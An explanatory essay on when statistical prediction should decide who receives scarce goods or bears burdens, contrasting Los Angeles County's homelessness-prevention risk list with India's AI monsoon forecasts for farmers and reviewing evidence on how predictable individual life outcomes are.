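# When machine prediction should decide who gets scarce goods or bears burdens

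## What is a prediction-based allocation decision?

A prediction-based allocation decision gives a person a scarce good, or imposes a burden on them, because of a statistical estimate of what will happen to that person. Judges consult such estimates when deciding whether to release or detain people before trial. Lenders use them to accept or refuse borrowers, and health systems use them to choose patients for extra care. A mistaken estimate can give the good or the burden to the wrong person. The deployer is the body that uses the model in its decisions, whether or not it built the model.

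### From county records to a phone call

Los Angeles County runs a programme that tries to reach people before they lose their homes. Several Bay Area communities run similar schemes, in which people ask for help and fill in a questionnaire about their risks. In Los Angeles, people do not apply; instead, staff cold-call those a model has selected, as CalMatters reported in *A New Homelessness Strategy With Roots in the South Bay Is Sweeping California* (2026).

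The process starts with records, such as the ten years of linked, de-identified county data described in *Predicting and Preventing Homelessness in Los Angeles* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2024). The data cover health care, benefits, jail and probation, and homeless services, and the researchers turn them into 580 variables. About 100,000 people are eligible for a prediction because they have stable housing and have recently used county health services. Some 7% of them will become homeless. This is the base rate, the share of a population in which the predicted outcome occurs.

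The county then needs a definition of "homeless" that a computer can apply. The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is called the target variable. In *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025), it is any sign of homelessness in benefits, homeless-services or health data. The county really cares about people losing their homes, which is called the construct. The target variable and the construct differ whenever someone sleeps in a car for a month and no agency records it.

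The model learns from past cases which patterns in the records tended to come before homelessness. It then gives each eligible person a risk score, their predicted chance of becoming homeless. A cut-off score determines who goes on a list of about 10,000 people. Roughly one in four of them become homeless, which is 3.5 times the base rate.

The programme serves only about 700 people a year and costs a little over $12,000 per household, so the county draws names from the list at random, screens them and phones them. Between May 2022 and February 2023 staff tried to reach 1,620 people and enrolled 335. Those who enrol get a case manager for four to six months and an average of $6,469 towards rent, debts, food or other expenses that threaten their housing. Whether someone gets the money therefore depends on the model, the random draw, the screening and whether they answer the phone.

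Nobody knows yet whether the pilot works. People who enrolled were 71% less likely to use shelters or street outreach than similar people who did not (1.8% against 6.2%). For any recorded homelessness, the outcome the model predicts, the relative gap was much smaller (26.6% against 30.9%) and not statistically significant. Enrolment was not random, and Blackwell and colleagues call the result an association. Results from their randomised trial are expected in 2027, but the county has already put more money into the pilot.

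### Three kinds of automated decision

Journalists and the public use the word "algorithm" for very different things. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort automated decisions into three types by what the computer takes over. Software may apply rules that people wrote, as when an agency codes its eligibility criteria for a benefit. It may imitate past human judgments, as when a model learns from teachers' marks to grade essays. Or it may derive a new rule from data by finding what best predicts an outcome the deployer cares about.

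Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make the differences plain with four imaginary ways for a college to automate admissions:

1. The college admits everyone with a test score above a threshold and at least one extracurricular activity. This is a hand-written rule.
2. A model learns from the past decisions of admissions officers and reproduces them. It imitates judgment and forecasts nothing.
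3. A model ranks high schools by how well their pupils are likely to do at college, and the college admits students from the schools near the top. This is a prediction, but about schools.
4. A model predicts each applicant's grade average at the end of the first year, and the college picks applicants with high predictions.

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimisation" only for the fourth version, in which a decision-maker uses machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and decides about that person based on the prediction. Their boundary between the third and fourth versions is the weakest, because an applicant from a low-ranked school loses the place just as surely under the third, and on coarser grounds. They accept that their boundaries blur in practice, for instance when an official treats a score as one consideration among several.

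Many scandals that people call "algorithmic" involve no prediction. Over about twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on data from the Post Office's faulty Horizon software. In Arkansas, a system for assessing who should get a state-provided caregiver asked whether the person had any foot problems, and an assessor answered no for one person because they were an amputee. Wang and colleagues also put Indiana's automated welfare system in this group, since it applied hand-coded eligibility rules. These failures are serious, but they result from bad code and rigid forms, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone can predict a person's future or should act on the prediction.

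The distinction also changes what an affected person can check. When software misapplies a written rule, the person can point to the rule. When a model imitates graders, a human grader can reread the essay. A model that predicts first-year grades has no earlier rule or judgment to check it against, because its weights are the ones that predicted best. The person can still dispute whether first-year grades are the right thing to predict.

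Having to state a goal can be useful. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, whose manually written rules put veterans ahead of households burdened by high rents, often without any stated reason. A predictive system would have forced the authorities to write down what they were trying to achieve. The drawback is that everything they value, including what people need and deserve, has to fit into one target variable. Wang and colleagues consider this so serious that they would presume such systems illegitimate until their developers show otherwise.

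### Measuring a prediction: 10,000 applicants and 500 places

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a support programme with 500 places, and 1,000 of them will come to harm without help. The base rate of harm is 10%, and the programme's capacity, the share of applicants it can serve, is 5%. Three ways of filling the places compare as follows.

| How the programme fills 500 places | At-risk people reached | Places that go to people not at risk | At-risk people refused | Precision | Recall |
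|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | about 50 | about 450 | about 950 | 10% | 5% |
| Good risk score | 250 | 250 | 750 | 50% | 25% |
| Perfect prediction | 500 | 0 | 500 | 100% | 50% |

Everyone who gets a place counts as flagged. A false positive is a flagged person for whom the outcome would not have occurred, and the good score produces 250 of these. A false negative is an unflagged person for whom the outcome does occur, and the score produces 750 of these. Which error is worse depends on what the deployer is allocating. A false positive wastes a place in a support programme, but in a bail court it means jailing someone who would have done nothing wrong.

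Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (250 of 500). Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the score flags (250 of 1,000). Capacity and the base rate tie the two together:

recall = precision × capacity ÷ base rate

With the good score, recall is 50% × 5% ÷ 10% = 25%. Since precision cannot exceed 100%, recall cannot exceed capacity divided by the base rate, which here is one half. Even if a flawless model identified all 1,000 people who would otherwise come to harm, the programme would have room for only half of them, and the other 500 would still be harmed. The programme can reach them only by adding places.

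By the same calculation, a Los Angeles list that holds a tenth of the eligible people, with a precision of about 24.5% and a base rate of 7%, should catch about 35% of those who become homeless, 3.5 times as many as a random list of the same size. The California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* (2024) reports that in test data the list still missed most of the people who became homeless in each of three groups, including 56% of Black residents, 63% of white residents and 65% of Hispanic residents.

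Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is nearly useless here. The good score classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 applicants correctly, flagging 250 and passing over 8,750. A programme that turned everyone away would also be correct for 9,000. When an outcome is rare, a model that a vendor calls "90% accurate" may therefore fail to identify anyone who will have it.

Two more measures describe the scores before anyone sets a cut-off. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. Calibration matters most when the deployer acts on the risk figure itself, such as by detaining everyone above a certain risk. But good calibration does not make a model useful for filling places. If 10% of the 10,000 applicants have the outcome, a model that gives each of them a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but does no better than the lottery.

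The usual measure of how well a model ranks people is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who will have the outcome than to a random person who will not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Wang and colleagues describe a proposed formula for allocating donor kidneys by the years of life that a transplant would add. Its AUC was 0.68, so it put 32% of patient pairs in the wrong order, and this low accuracy was one reason the proposal failed.

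An AUC averages over the whole ranking, but a programme with 500 places uses only the top, so the AUC does not translate directly into people reached. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the good score in the table has an AUC of roughly 0.81, and a score with an AUC of 0.68 would reach roughly 140 of the 1,000. That is nearly three times as many as the lottery reaches, but about 860 people would still go without help.

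### Where the practice came from

Prediction-based allocation dates to the 1920s, when American researchers drew up parole tables. These sorted prisoners by facts in their files and showed how often earlier parolees with similar files had broken the terms of their parole. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked more generally whether experienced professionals or formulas predict better. His book reviewed twenty studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* recounts that the formulas consistently predicted more accurately, and that clinical psychologists reacted with hostility.

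Later reviews mostly support Meehl, though they find a smaller advantage for formulas than his reputation suggests. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* compares informal judgment with fixed procedures, such as equations, across 136 studies. According to lecture slides from the University of Minnesota, the formula did better in 63 of them, the clinician did better in 8, and the two were about even in 65. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) also found formulas somewhat more accurate, across 67 studies of mental health practitioners. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a wider survey that put the advantage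 at about an eighth of a standard deviation. Because the two methods often perform about equally well, the case for formulas rests at least as much on their low cost and consistency as on their greater accuracy.

One objection is that professionals notice things that are missing from the data. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) quotes a 1989 reply from Meehl and two colleagues that "access to additional information often does nothing to close the gap". Yet in the eight studies in which clinicians predicted better than formulas, the only consistent feature was that the clinicians had received more data. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) asks a better question than which of the two predicts more accurately: can human judgment add anything to the best formula that a deployer could feasibly use? Meehl's evidence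 does not settle that question, and it has no bearing on whether an accurate prediction is a good reason to refuse somebody something.

Lenders built the first mass application, the credit score. In the 2010s, digital records and machine learning made it practical to fit models to hundreds of variables, and vendors introduced them in one public service after another. But FICO, the American credit-scoring company, found that complex models did only slightly better than simple regression, and kept the regression because people could interpret it.

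The practice is now routine in many fields. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists bail decisions, sepsis alerts in hospitals, warnings about pupils likely to drop out, the profiling of jobseekers, credit, hiring, child welfare, benefit fraud and homeless services. More than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk assessment tools. The systems range from a regression on a few numbers to large language models that read text, and Liu and colleagues argue that the same questions apply to all of them. Wang and colleagues found 47 applications in a search of 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight that were in use and had serious effects on people's lives. Not all 47 were working systems, because the search also included uses that existed only as a public dataset or a proposal in an academic paper.

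## Why is forecasting the weather easier to justify than ranking people?

In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers the chance that the monsoon would reach their area in each of the next few weeks. AI weather models supplied much of the information. Like the list of names in Los Angeles, the messages relied on uncertain machine predictions, and a wrong one could seriously harm a poor household. The messages are still much easier to defend than the list, and accuracy explains only part of the difference.

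### How India made and checked the forecast

Farmers without irrigation try to plant just as continuous rain begins, which gives them a long growing season. If they plant after an early shower and a dry spell follows, the seed can die. Public forecasts were little help. The India Meteorological Department predicts weeks ahead when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at India's southern tip, but that date is only weakly correlated with when the rains start elsewhere. Its forecasts of the monsoon's progress inland looked only one to three days ahead.

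Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) compared six AI weather models and one physics-based model in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*. They ran the open models on past seasons, some as far back as 1965, and checked the results against rain gauges. Up to about 15 days ahead, nearly all the models predicted the local start of the rains better than the historical average date did. At 16 to 30 days, most were no better than the average. The models were also overconfident. The rains came less often than the predicted probabilities implied.

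The average date is an easy opponent, though. A farmer who has seen no rain by late June knows that it is still to come. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, therefore built a tougher baseline that updates as the season goes on:

chance of onset next week, given none so far = historical chance of onset in that week ÷ historical chance of onset after today

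In one region, the rains have historically started in the week after 26 June in 9% of years. They start after 26 June in only about a fifth of years, so for a farmer still waiting on that date, the chance that they start in the next week is 42%. More than a week ahead, the AI models alone did not reliably beat this baseline, and the researchers concluded that nobody should send farmers forecasts from those models alone.

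The researchers therefore combined the baseline with rainfall predictions from two of the models, Google's NeuralGCM and the AIFS of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They used a regression on past seasons to weight each source according to how far ahead the forecast looked, and to correct the overconfidence. They tested the blend on each year from 2000 to 2024 after fitting it to the other years. One week ahead, its Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened) was about 15% lower than the tougher baseline's. The advantage shrank for longer-range forecasts but lasted to four weeks.

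In 2025, the monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, and news coverage suggested an early season. Its northward advance then stalled for more than two weeks. The blended forecast predicted the pause, and according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), no other forecast warned farmers of it. The forecast's Brier score was about 20% better than the historical averages' score, partly because the averages did badly in such an unusual year. The people who built the forecast also graded it, but they had publicly archived each prediction when they made it. They also report that the first message went out too late in seven of the grid squares, each about 200 km across, where the rains had already begun.

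India launched another AI-assisted monsoon forecasting system in May 2026. It covers 3,196 blocks (local administrative areas) and has a stated error of about four days, according to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026).

AI has also improved hurricane forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Its forecasters consult Google DeepMind's model alongside physics-based ones. That model predicted storms' paths very well in the 2025 Atlantic season. The AIFS, one of the two models in India's blend, predicts tropical cyclone tracks better than leading physics-based models, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth.

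### What forecasts did for farmers

The best evidence on whether forecasts help farmers comes from a randomised trial in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana. The trial tested a different forecast from the one India sent out in 2025. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, summarises it in *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*. Researchers gave households in 100 villages a prediction of the monsoon's start about 40 days ahead. They offered insurance instead in 50 other villages and nothing in the remaining 100.

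Every household with the forecast got the same prediction of an average start. Farmers who had expected early rain got bad news and cut the land they planted by 22%. Those who had expected late rain planted 21% more land and were 36% more likely to grow a cash crop. Farmers who had expected an average start changed nothing. This pattern is hard to explain except by the forecast, since farmers responded to the same prediction in opposite ways depending on what they had believed.

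Food consumption per person rose by 7% in the villages that received the forecast, and an overall index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, which is small. The effects on profit are much less certain because severe floods hit the area. Among farmers who were not flooded, profit fell by an estimated $341 in the disappointed group and rose by an estimated $493 in the pleasantly surprised group.

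Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's profit is a poor test of a forecast. A cautious farmer who receives an accurate warning may buy drought-tolerant seed with a lower expected yield and be better off for the security. Aitken and colleagues would instead ask whether farmers change their decisions. But people also change their plans in response to bad forecasts, so this test is reasonable only if the probabilities are well calibrated and farmers understand them.

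Other trials had similar results. The Innovation Commission counts six, and farmers changed their behaviour in five of them. Four trials that measured profits or cost savings found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer. In the Maharashtra trial, which found no effect, farmers were getting up to a hundred messages a month about weather, prices and crops, and may not have noticed the forecasts.

Nobody has yet measured the return on the 2025 programme. The economist Michael Kremer, who helped lead it, projects more than $100 in benefits for every dollar the government spent, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth. The programme cost about $0.027 per farmer, so for his projection to hold, the average farmer would have to gain about $2.70, roughly half the smallest gain in the trials. That is plausible, but many of the 38 million farmers may never have read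 the text message. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison in the state of Odisha, but PxD, a nonprofit that advises farmers by phone, had posted no results by July 2026. The comparison will measure only what voice calls add to text messages, because both groups received the texts.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015), the most influential argument for using prediction in public policy, compares two policymakers' decisions about rain. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella, so he only needs to know how likely rain is.

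The mathematics is short. Let the payoff π depend on an action a and an outcome y. A small change in the action then changes the payoff by

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂y × ∂y/∂a)

The term ∂π/∂a is the direct value of the action. It depends on y, because an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so estimating it requires predicting y. The part in brackets is the value the action has through changing y, and estimating that requires causal knowledge. Umbrellas do not affect rain, so ∂y/∂a is zero and prediction is enough. A rain dance has no direct value and could help only by bringing rain, so only the part in brackets remains.

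Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows π, the payoff from each combination of action and outcome. Everybody knows the payoffs when deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A farmer deciding about planting knows a good deal about what determines them, such as the soil, the savings and a relative's wages, but the ministry knows very little. The monsoon programme works because the ministry supplies only the prediction and leaves farmers to judge the payoffs for themselves. An official who allocates scarce goods has to judge the payoffs for other people.

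Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of hip and knee replacement. About 500,000 Americans a year have one under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, at roughly $15,000 each. Recovery takes months, so for someone who dies soon afterwards the operation brings pain and expense with little benefit. They trained a model on 65,395 past patients to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on another 32,695. Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period, compared with 24% among the tenth with the highest predicted risk.

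They then simulated giving that riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients at moderate risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

Wang and colleagues reply that this decision is unlike choosing whether to carry an umbrella. The model predicts death, but not who would gain most from a new hip, and patients recover at different speeds. Patients also differ in how much risk they will accept for a chance of walking without pain, and nobody asks them about this. For every futile operation avoided, wrong predictions would delay surgery for almost four people.

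Some of these objections can be answered. Kleinberg and colleagues found that signs of how much a patient might benefit, such as visits to the doctor for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk. They propose postponing operations, while Wang and colleagues treat postponement as refusal. The freed operations would go to other people in pain. The ratio of wrongly postponed operations to futile ones avoided also depends on the cut-off. For the riskiest 1% alone, the simulation implies a ratio of about 1.5, and Wang and colleagues accept that their objection is weaker there.

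But the figures do not determine how many months of pain for one patient are worth an earlier operation for another. Wang and colleagues are right that this is more than a prediction problem. The same model would raise far fewer objections if surgeons told patients their risk and let them decide, as the ministry did with farmers.

Wang and colleagues go further, saying they have encountered no problem in which the best intervention can be found without causal modelling. That seems slightly too strong. Kleinberg and colleagues also list predicting how long a spell of unemployment will last, to help the worker decide how much to save, which is much like using a rain forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella. But most of the uses they list are different. For instance, choosing which young people to enrol in a violence-prevention programme depends on what the programme does for each of them.

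*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (2024), by Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, makes a stronger claim than the 2015 paper, with which it shares two authors. It estimates the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and finds that every one brings large benefits at no net cost to the government. Yet it recommends more development and careful evaluation, and does not conclude that governments should necessarily expand these systems. The result is a reason to keep looking for good uses, but allocating scarce goods still requires more than an accurate prediction, unlike deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

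### What sets the monsoon forecast apart

A monsoon forecast does not affect when the rain comes, though it may lower the price of cotton if enough farmers respond by planting it. Predictions about people can change the outcomes they predict. For example, when a lender charges a borrower more because it considers them risky, it makes default more likely. Some forecasts that don't single anyone out have the same weakness. If a traffic app sends every driver down a quiet road, the road will fill up.

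Everyone also finds out quickly whether a weather forecast was right. In 2026 the Meteorological Department's conventional forecast, which is separate from the AI system for blocks, predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May. The rains arrived nine days late, on 4 June (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*), and a Deccan Chronicle editorial criticised the miss the next day (*Monsoon*, 2026). The department's forecast for the whole season was within its margin of error. It predicted 90% of average rainfall, give or take 4%, and the season ended 12% below normal (Dayanidhi, 2026, *Monsoon 2026 report card*). By contrast, a hospital that puts off a hip replacement does not find out how well the patient would have done with it.

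One farmer can use a forecast without taking it away from another, so economists call it a non-rival good. Farmers also pass forecasts on. The Innovation Commission notes that farmers in Pakistan whose neighbours had received forecasts changed their own behaviour even if they had received none. By contrast, the Los Angeles programme has room for about 700 households a year, so giving a place to one family means another family can't have it. A forecast can still lead farmers to compete for something scarce, such as seed, and whoever distributes the seed must then decide who gets it.

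Farmers can also ignore the message. Aitken and colleagues sent probabilities so that each household could set its own threshold for acting. A 30% chance that the first rains will fail may keep a household that lives entirely off its crop from planting, while a household with a salary may plant anyway. Farmers also learn which forecasts to trust, and in parts of India where seasonal forecasts are more accurate, they respond to them more. A defendant cannot set the threshold for detention or opt out of a court whose predictions are poor.

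Errors in monsoon forecasts only partly average out. A bad forecast misleads a whole district in the same week, and about half of India's cultivated land depends on rain alone. The errors may balance out over many seasons, but only for households that get through the bad seasons.

Averaging works much better for totals. Los Angeles County has about 100,000 people eligible for a prediction, each with an average risk of 7%, so it should expect about 7,000 of them to become homeless. If the cases were independent, the standard deviation would be at most

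√(100,000 × 0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 81

and the true number would almost always fall within about 160 of 7,000, an error of 2%. The county's list of individuals, meanwhile, is wrong about roughly three names in four. A jump in rents would break the independence assumption by pushing up everyone's risk together, so real totals are harder to forecast than this. Still, a county can know fairly well how many people will need help while knowing very little about which ones.

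Ranking people for scarce goods requires weighing their competing claims, which forecasting the weather does not, and risk is only one ground for a claim. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in the United States, officials could have ranked people by their predicted chance of dying. Instead, they used broad categories and put health workers near the front, which Wang and colleagues describe as partly a just return for the danger those workers had faced. More accurate predictions of deaths could not have shown whether giving them priority was right.

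### When planning turns into allocation

Much public planning falls between a weather forecast and a risk score. Suppose a hospital expects 300 emergency admissions next week and schedules its nurses accordingly. If the forecast is too high, some nurses have little to do. If it is too low, the hospital pays overtime and patients wait longer. Either way, nobody loses a bed because of a prediction about them. But if the managers respond to the same forecast by cancelling 40 planned operations, the hospital has moved from planning to allocation, because somebody has to choose the 40 patients, each of whom has a claim to be treated.

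Similarly, a child welfare office is planning when it forecasts how many families it will see to decide how many caseworkers to hire. Once the number of caseworkers is fixed and the office uses predictions to decide which families get a visit, it is allocating. In general, planning becomes allocation when some people must go without something, or bear a burden, because of a prediction they cannot overrule.

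Flood forecasts often help people plan without deciding who gets scarce goods. Studies cited by the Innovation Commission found that warnings one to ten days ahead led people in Bangladesh to evacuate in time, and that warnings two to four days ahead cut medical costs by 30% in the Indian state of Bihar. Using forecasts to send aid is different because supplies are limited. *Around 200 districts flagged for El Nino impact* (Shagun, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after a weak monsoon was forecast, India's government prioritized 150 to 200 vulnerable districts when updating its drought plans. A family just outside a listed district may be as badly off as one inside it.

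Directing aid to places is easier to justify than directing it to individuals. Aid does not change the weather, officials pass no judgement on anyone's character or conduct, and it soon becomes clear which districts are dry. A government can hold some aid back for places the forecast missed.

Policing by place does not have these advantages. PredPol is software that predicts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. Wang and colleagues do not count it as predictive optimisation because it makes no decisions about individuals. That fits their definition, but the patrols still burden particular people. Residents cannot decline the extra patrols, and police will stop some residents they would otherwise have left alone. The forecast can also influence the data used to check it, because police record more crime where they spend more time.

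### Four scales of justification

Wang and colleagues describe four considerations, each a matter of degree, that affect how much justification an allocation decision needs. It needs more when the deployer exercises public power, when the people affected have no alternative, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. Their least troubling example is a travel agency that predicts who may soon want a holiday and sends those people offers. Below is a comparison of four cases.

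| Decision | Who decides | Alternatives | Consequences | Burden or opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending holiday offers | Private firm | Many | Trivial | Opportunity |
| Shortlisting job applicants | Usually a private firm | Other employers | Serious | Opportunity |
| Choosing households for help with rent in Los Angeles | County | Few | Severe | Opportunity |
| Detaining a defendant before trial | Court | None | Severe | Burden |

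The scales apply only to predictions used for allocation. Indian farmers got the monsoon forecast from their government, had few other sources, and depended on the rain for their livelihoods. But the forecast needed comparatively little justification because the ministry used it to inform farmers and left the decisions to them.

Private organisations can have as much power over people as public ones. They run the SAT and GRE admissions tests, which many applicants have no alternative to taking, and companies sell courts the risk scores they use. Burdens and opportunities are also hard to separate. Los Angeles County offers an opportunity when it phones a household about help with the rent, but a family that it passes over, and that then loses its home, is likely to feel the decision as a burden.

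## How accurately can individual outcomes be predicted, and how accurate is enough?

A court that uses predictions to decide whom to jail needs more accurate ones than a travel agency that uses them to decide who gets holiday offers. For most outcomes in people's lives, the best models do only somewhat better than guessing the average. Large language models have improved on this mainly in predicting the order and timing of events. A weak prediction can still be worth using if little is lost when it is wrong, or if the alternative is a lottery.

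### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017, 160 teams competed to predict how life had turned out for a group of American teenagers and their families. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes this contest, the Fragile Families Challenge. The contest used data from a study that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, visited the families' homes, and tested the children's vocabulary and reading.

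The teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, and whether the family had been through an eviction, a layoff or job training. The organisers revealed the true outcomes for half the families, so that teams could train their models, and used the other half for scoring. The measure was R²:

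R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than with guessing the average, and a score of 0.05 means it was 2.5% smaller.

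The organisers also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. Although the teams used very different methods, the predictions of the two most dissimilar entries for each outcome were closer to each other than the best entry's predictions were to the actual outcomes. This makes it hard to blame the result on poor modelling.

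To test whether the organisers had happened to choose six unpredictable outcomes, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, trained up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 outcomes from the same study. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median improvement over a regression on a single variable was 0.01.

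Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with R² reaching 0.62 for the teenager's height and 0.53 for household income. But a model given only a child's sex and height ranking at nine predicted height at fifteen as well as the winner did. Many of the most predictable outcomes tend to persist, and for these an elaborate model adds little to an earlier measurement.

Liu and colleagues cite similar findings from elsewhere, in which predictors that used a single variable, or only neighbourhood or school-district data, were competitive with complex models.

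A prediction with a low R² can still be useful. Being on Los Angeles County's list predicts homelessness with an R² of only about 0.05, as low as the Challenge's worst results. Yet the list includes 3.5 times as many people at risk as a random list would. R² is also hard to compare between outcomes with different base rates, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out. In the Challenge's training data, for example, 6% of families had been evicted and 21% had experienced a layoff.

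### Why lives resist prediction

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) went back to 40 of the families and asked what had happened. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far from the best Challenge model's predictions.

The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy given the pseudonym Charles, who reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and in the term being measured he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother stopped this. Another student, Bella, lost her father after the last round of data that the model used. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour, whom the survey didn't cover, had got her ready for school every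 morning when she was small.

Lundberg and colleagues split a model's expected error into two parts:

expected squared error = variation among people with identical data + squared error in estimating their average

The first part is irreducible error. Two children may look identical in the data and still get different grades, and no algorithm can tell them apart without more information. The second part is learning error, which occurs when a model has too few examples to estimate the average grade accurately for each kind of child.

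More data improves predictions only to a limited extent. Adding people reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding variables can reduce irreducible error, but it may increase learning error because fewer people share any given combination of answers. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, they would have 2 to the power of 12,942 possible combinations of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

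These stories are explanations after the fact, and 40 families are too few to show how much of the error comes from each source. But a better algorithm could not have predicted Bella's grades, because her father was still alive when the data ended. Lundberg and colleagues expect better results over very short periods, or where the same outcome measured earlier is a good guide. This is relevant to deployers because many tools in social services predict outcomes only weeks or months ahead. However, Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested their models on children of the same age in the same years, whereas a deployed model has to predict a future that may differ from its training data.

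### Have registers and language models raised the ceiling?

Government registers cover far more people than surveys do. In 2024, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, and some of the teams could train on the records of about four million people. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, report the results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and it is high only if both are:

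F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best register model, a conventional ensemble of decision trees, had an F1 of 0.59. It identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked had one, against a base rate of 15%. A regression on a few demographic facts scored only 0.19. A fine-tuned large language model and a transformer (the type of neural network behind such models) trained on life histories both scored 0.57. Training on more than about 100,000 people brought hardly any improvement.

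Models trained on a survey did better, even though they had fewer than 1,000 training cases with known outcomes. The best had an F1 of 0.76. Part of the advantage came from a higher base rate among the survey's respondents, but the survey model also had smaller errors when both models predicted the same people. Its main advantage was that the survey asked people whether they planned to have children. A regression on that answer alone scored 0.64, and most of the submitted survey models did no better. A deployer may learn more by asking people a direct question than by analyzing millions of records, although people have less reason to answer candidly when a place depends on their answer.

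Births are also a rare case where researchers can estimate the role of chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose plans were fully known and never changed, so the only uncertainty came from luck in conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure. Even then, the best possible F1 was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and on how many births result from contraceptive failure. The actual models scored well below this. Better data might close some of the gap, but some of it reflects luck in work, health and relationships, which the simulation left out.

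The clearest progress since then comes from *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which represented the lives of about 65,000 Germans as written sequences of events and fine-tuned a language model to continue them. The model correctly predicted both the next event and the person's age at the time in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional model. For the event alone, the gap was much smaller (61.6% against 58.2%). Some next events are close to certain, such as the end of military service after its start. Officials usually need a different kind of prediction, such as whether a particular family will lose its home this year.

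Other results are similarly mixed. *LABOR-LLM* (2024) predicts workers' next jobs more accurately than earlier methods. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues turned Dutch register data into written summaries of six million lives. Their language model predicted births better than a simple demographic benchmark. Its predictions improved when they added a tree-based model's predictions to the summaries, which evidently supplied information that the language model's own predictions lacked.

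*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) reported that leading language models predicted individuals' withheld answers and choices with an average accuracy of 39% to 42%, and that a model trained for the purpose reached 50%. Most of the predictions were of answers to questionnaires that people had already filled in, which should be easier to predict than events years away.

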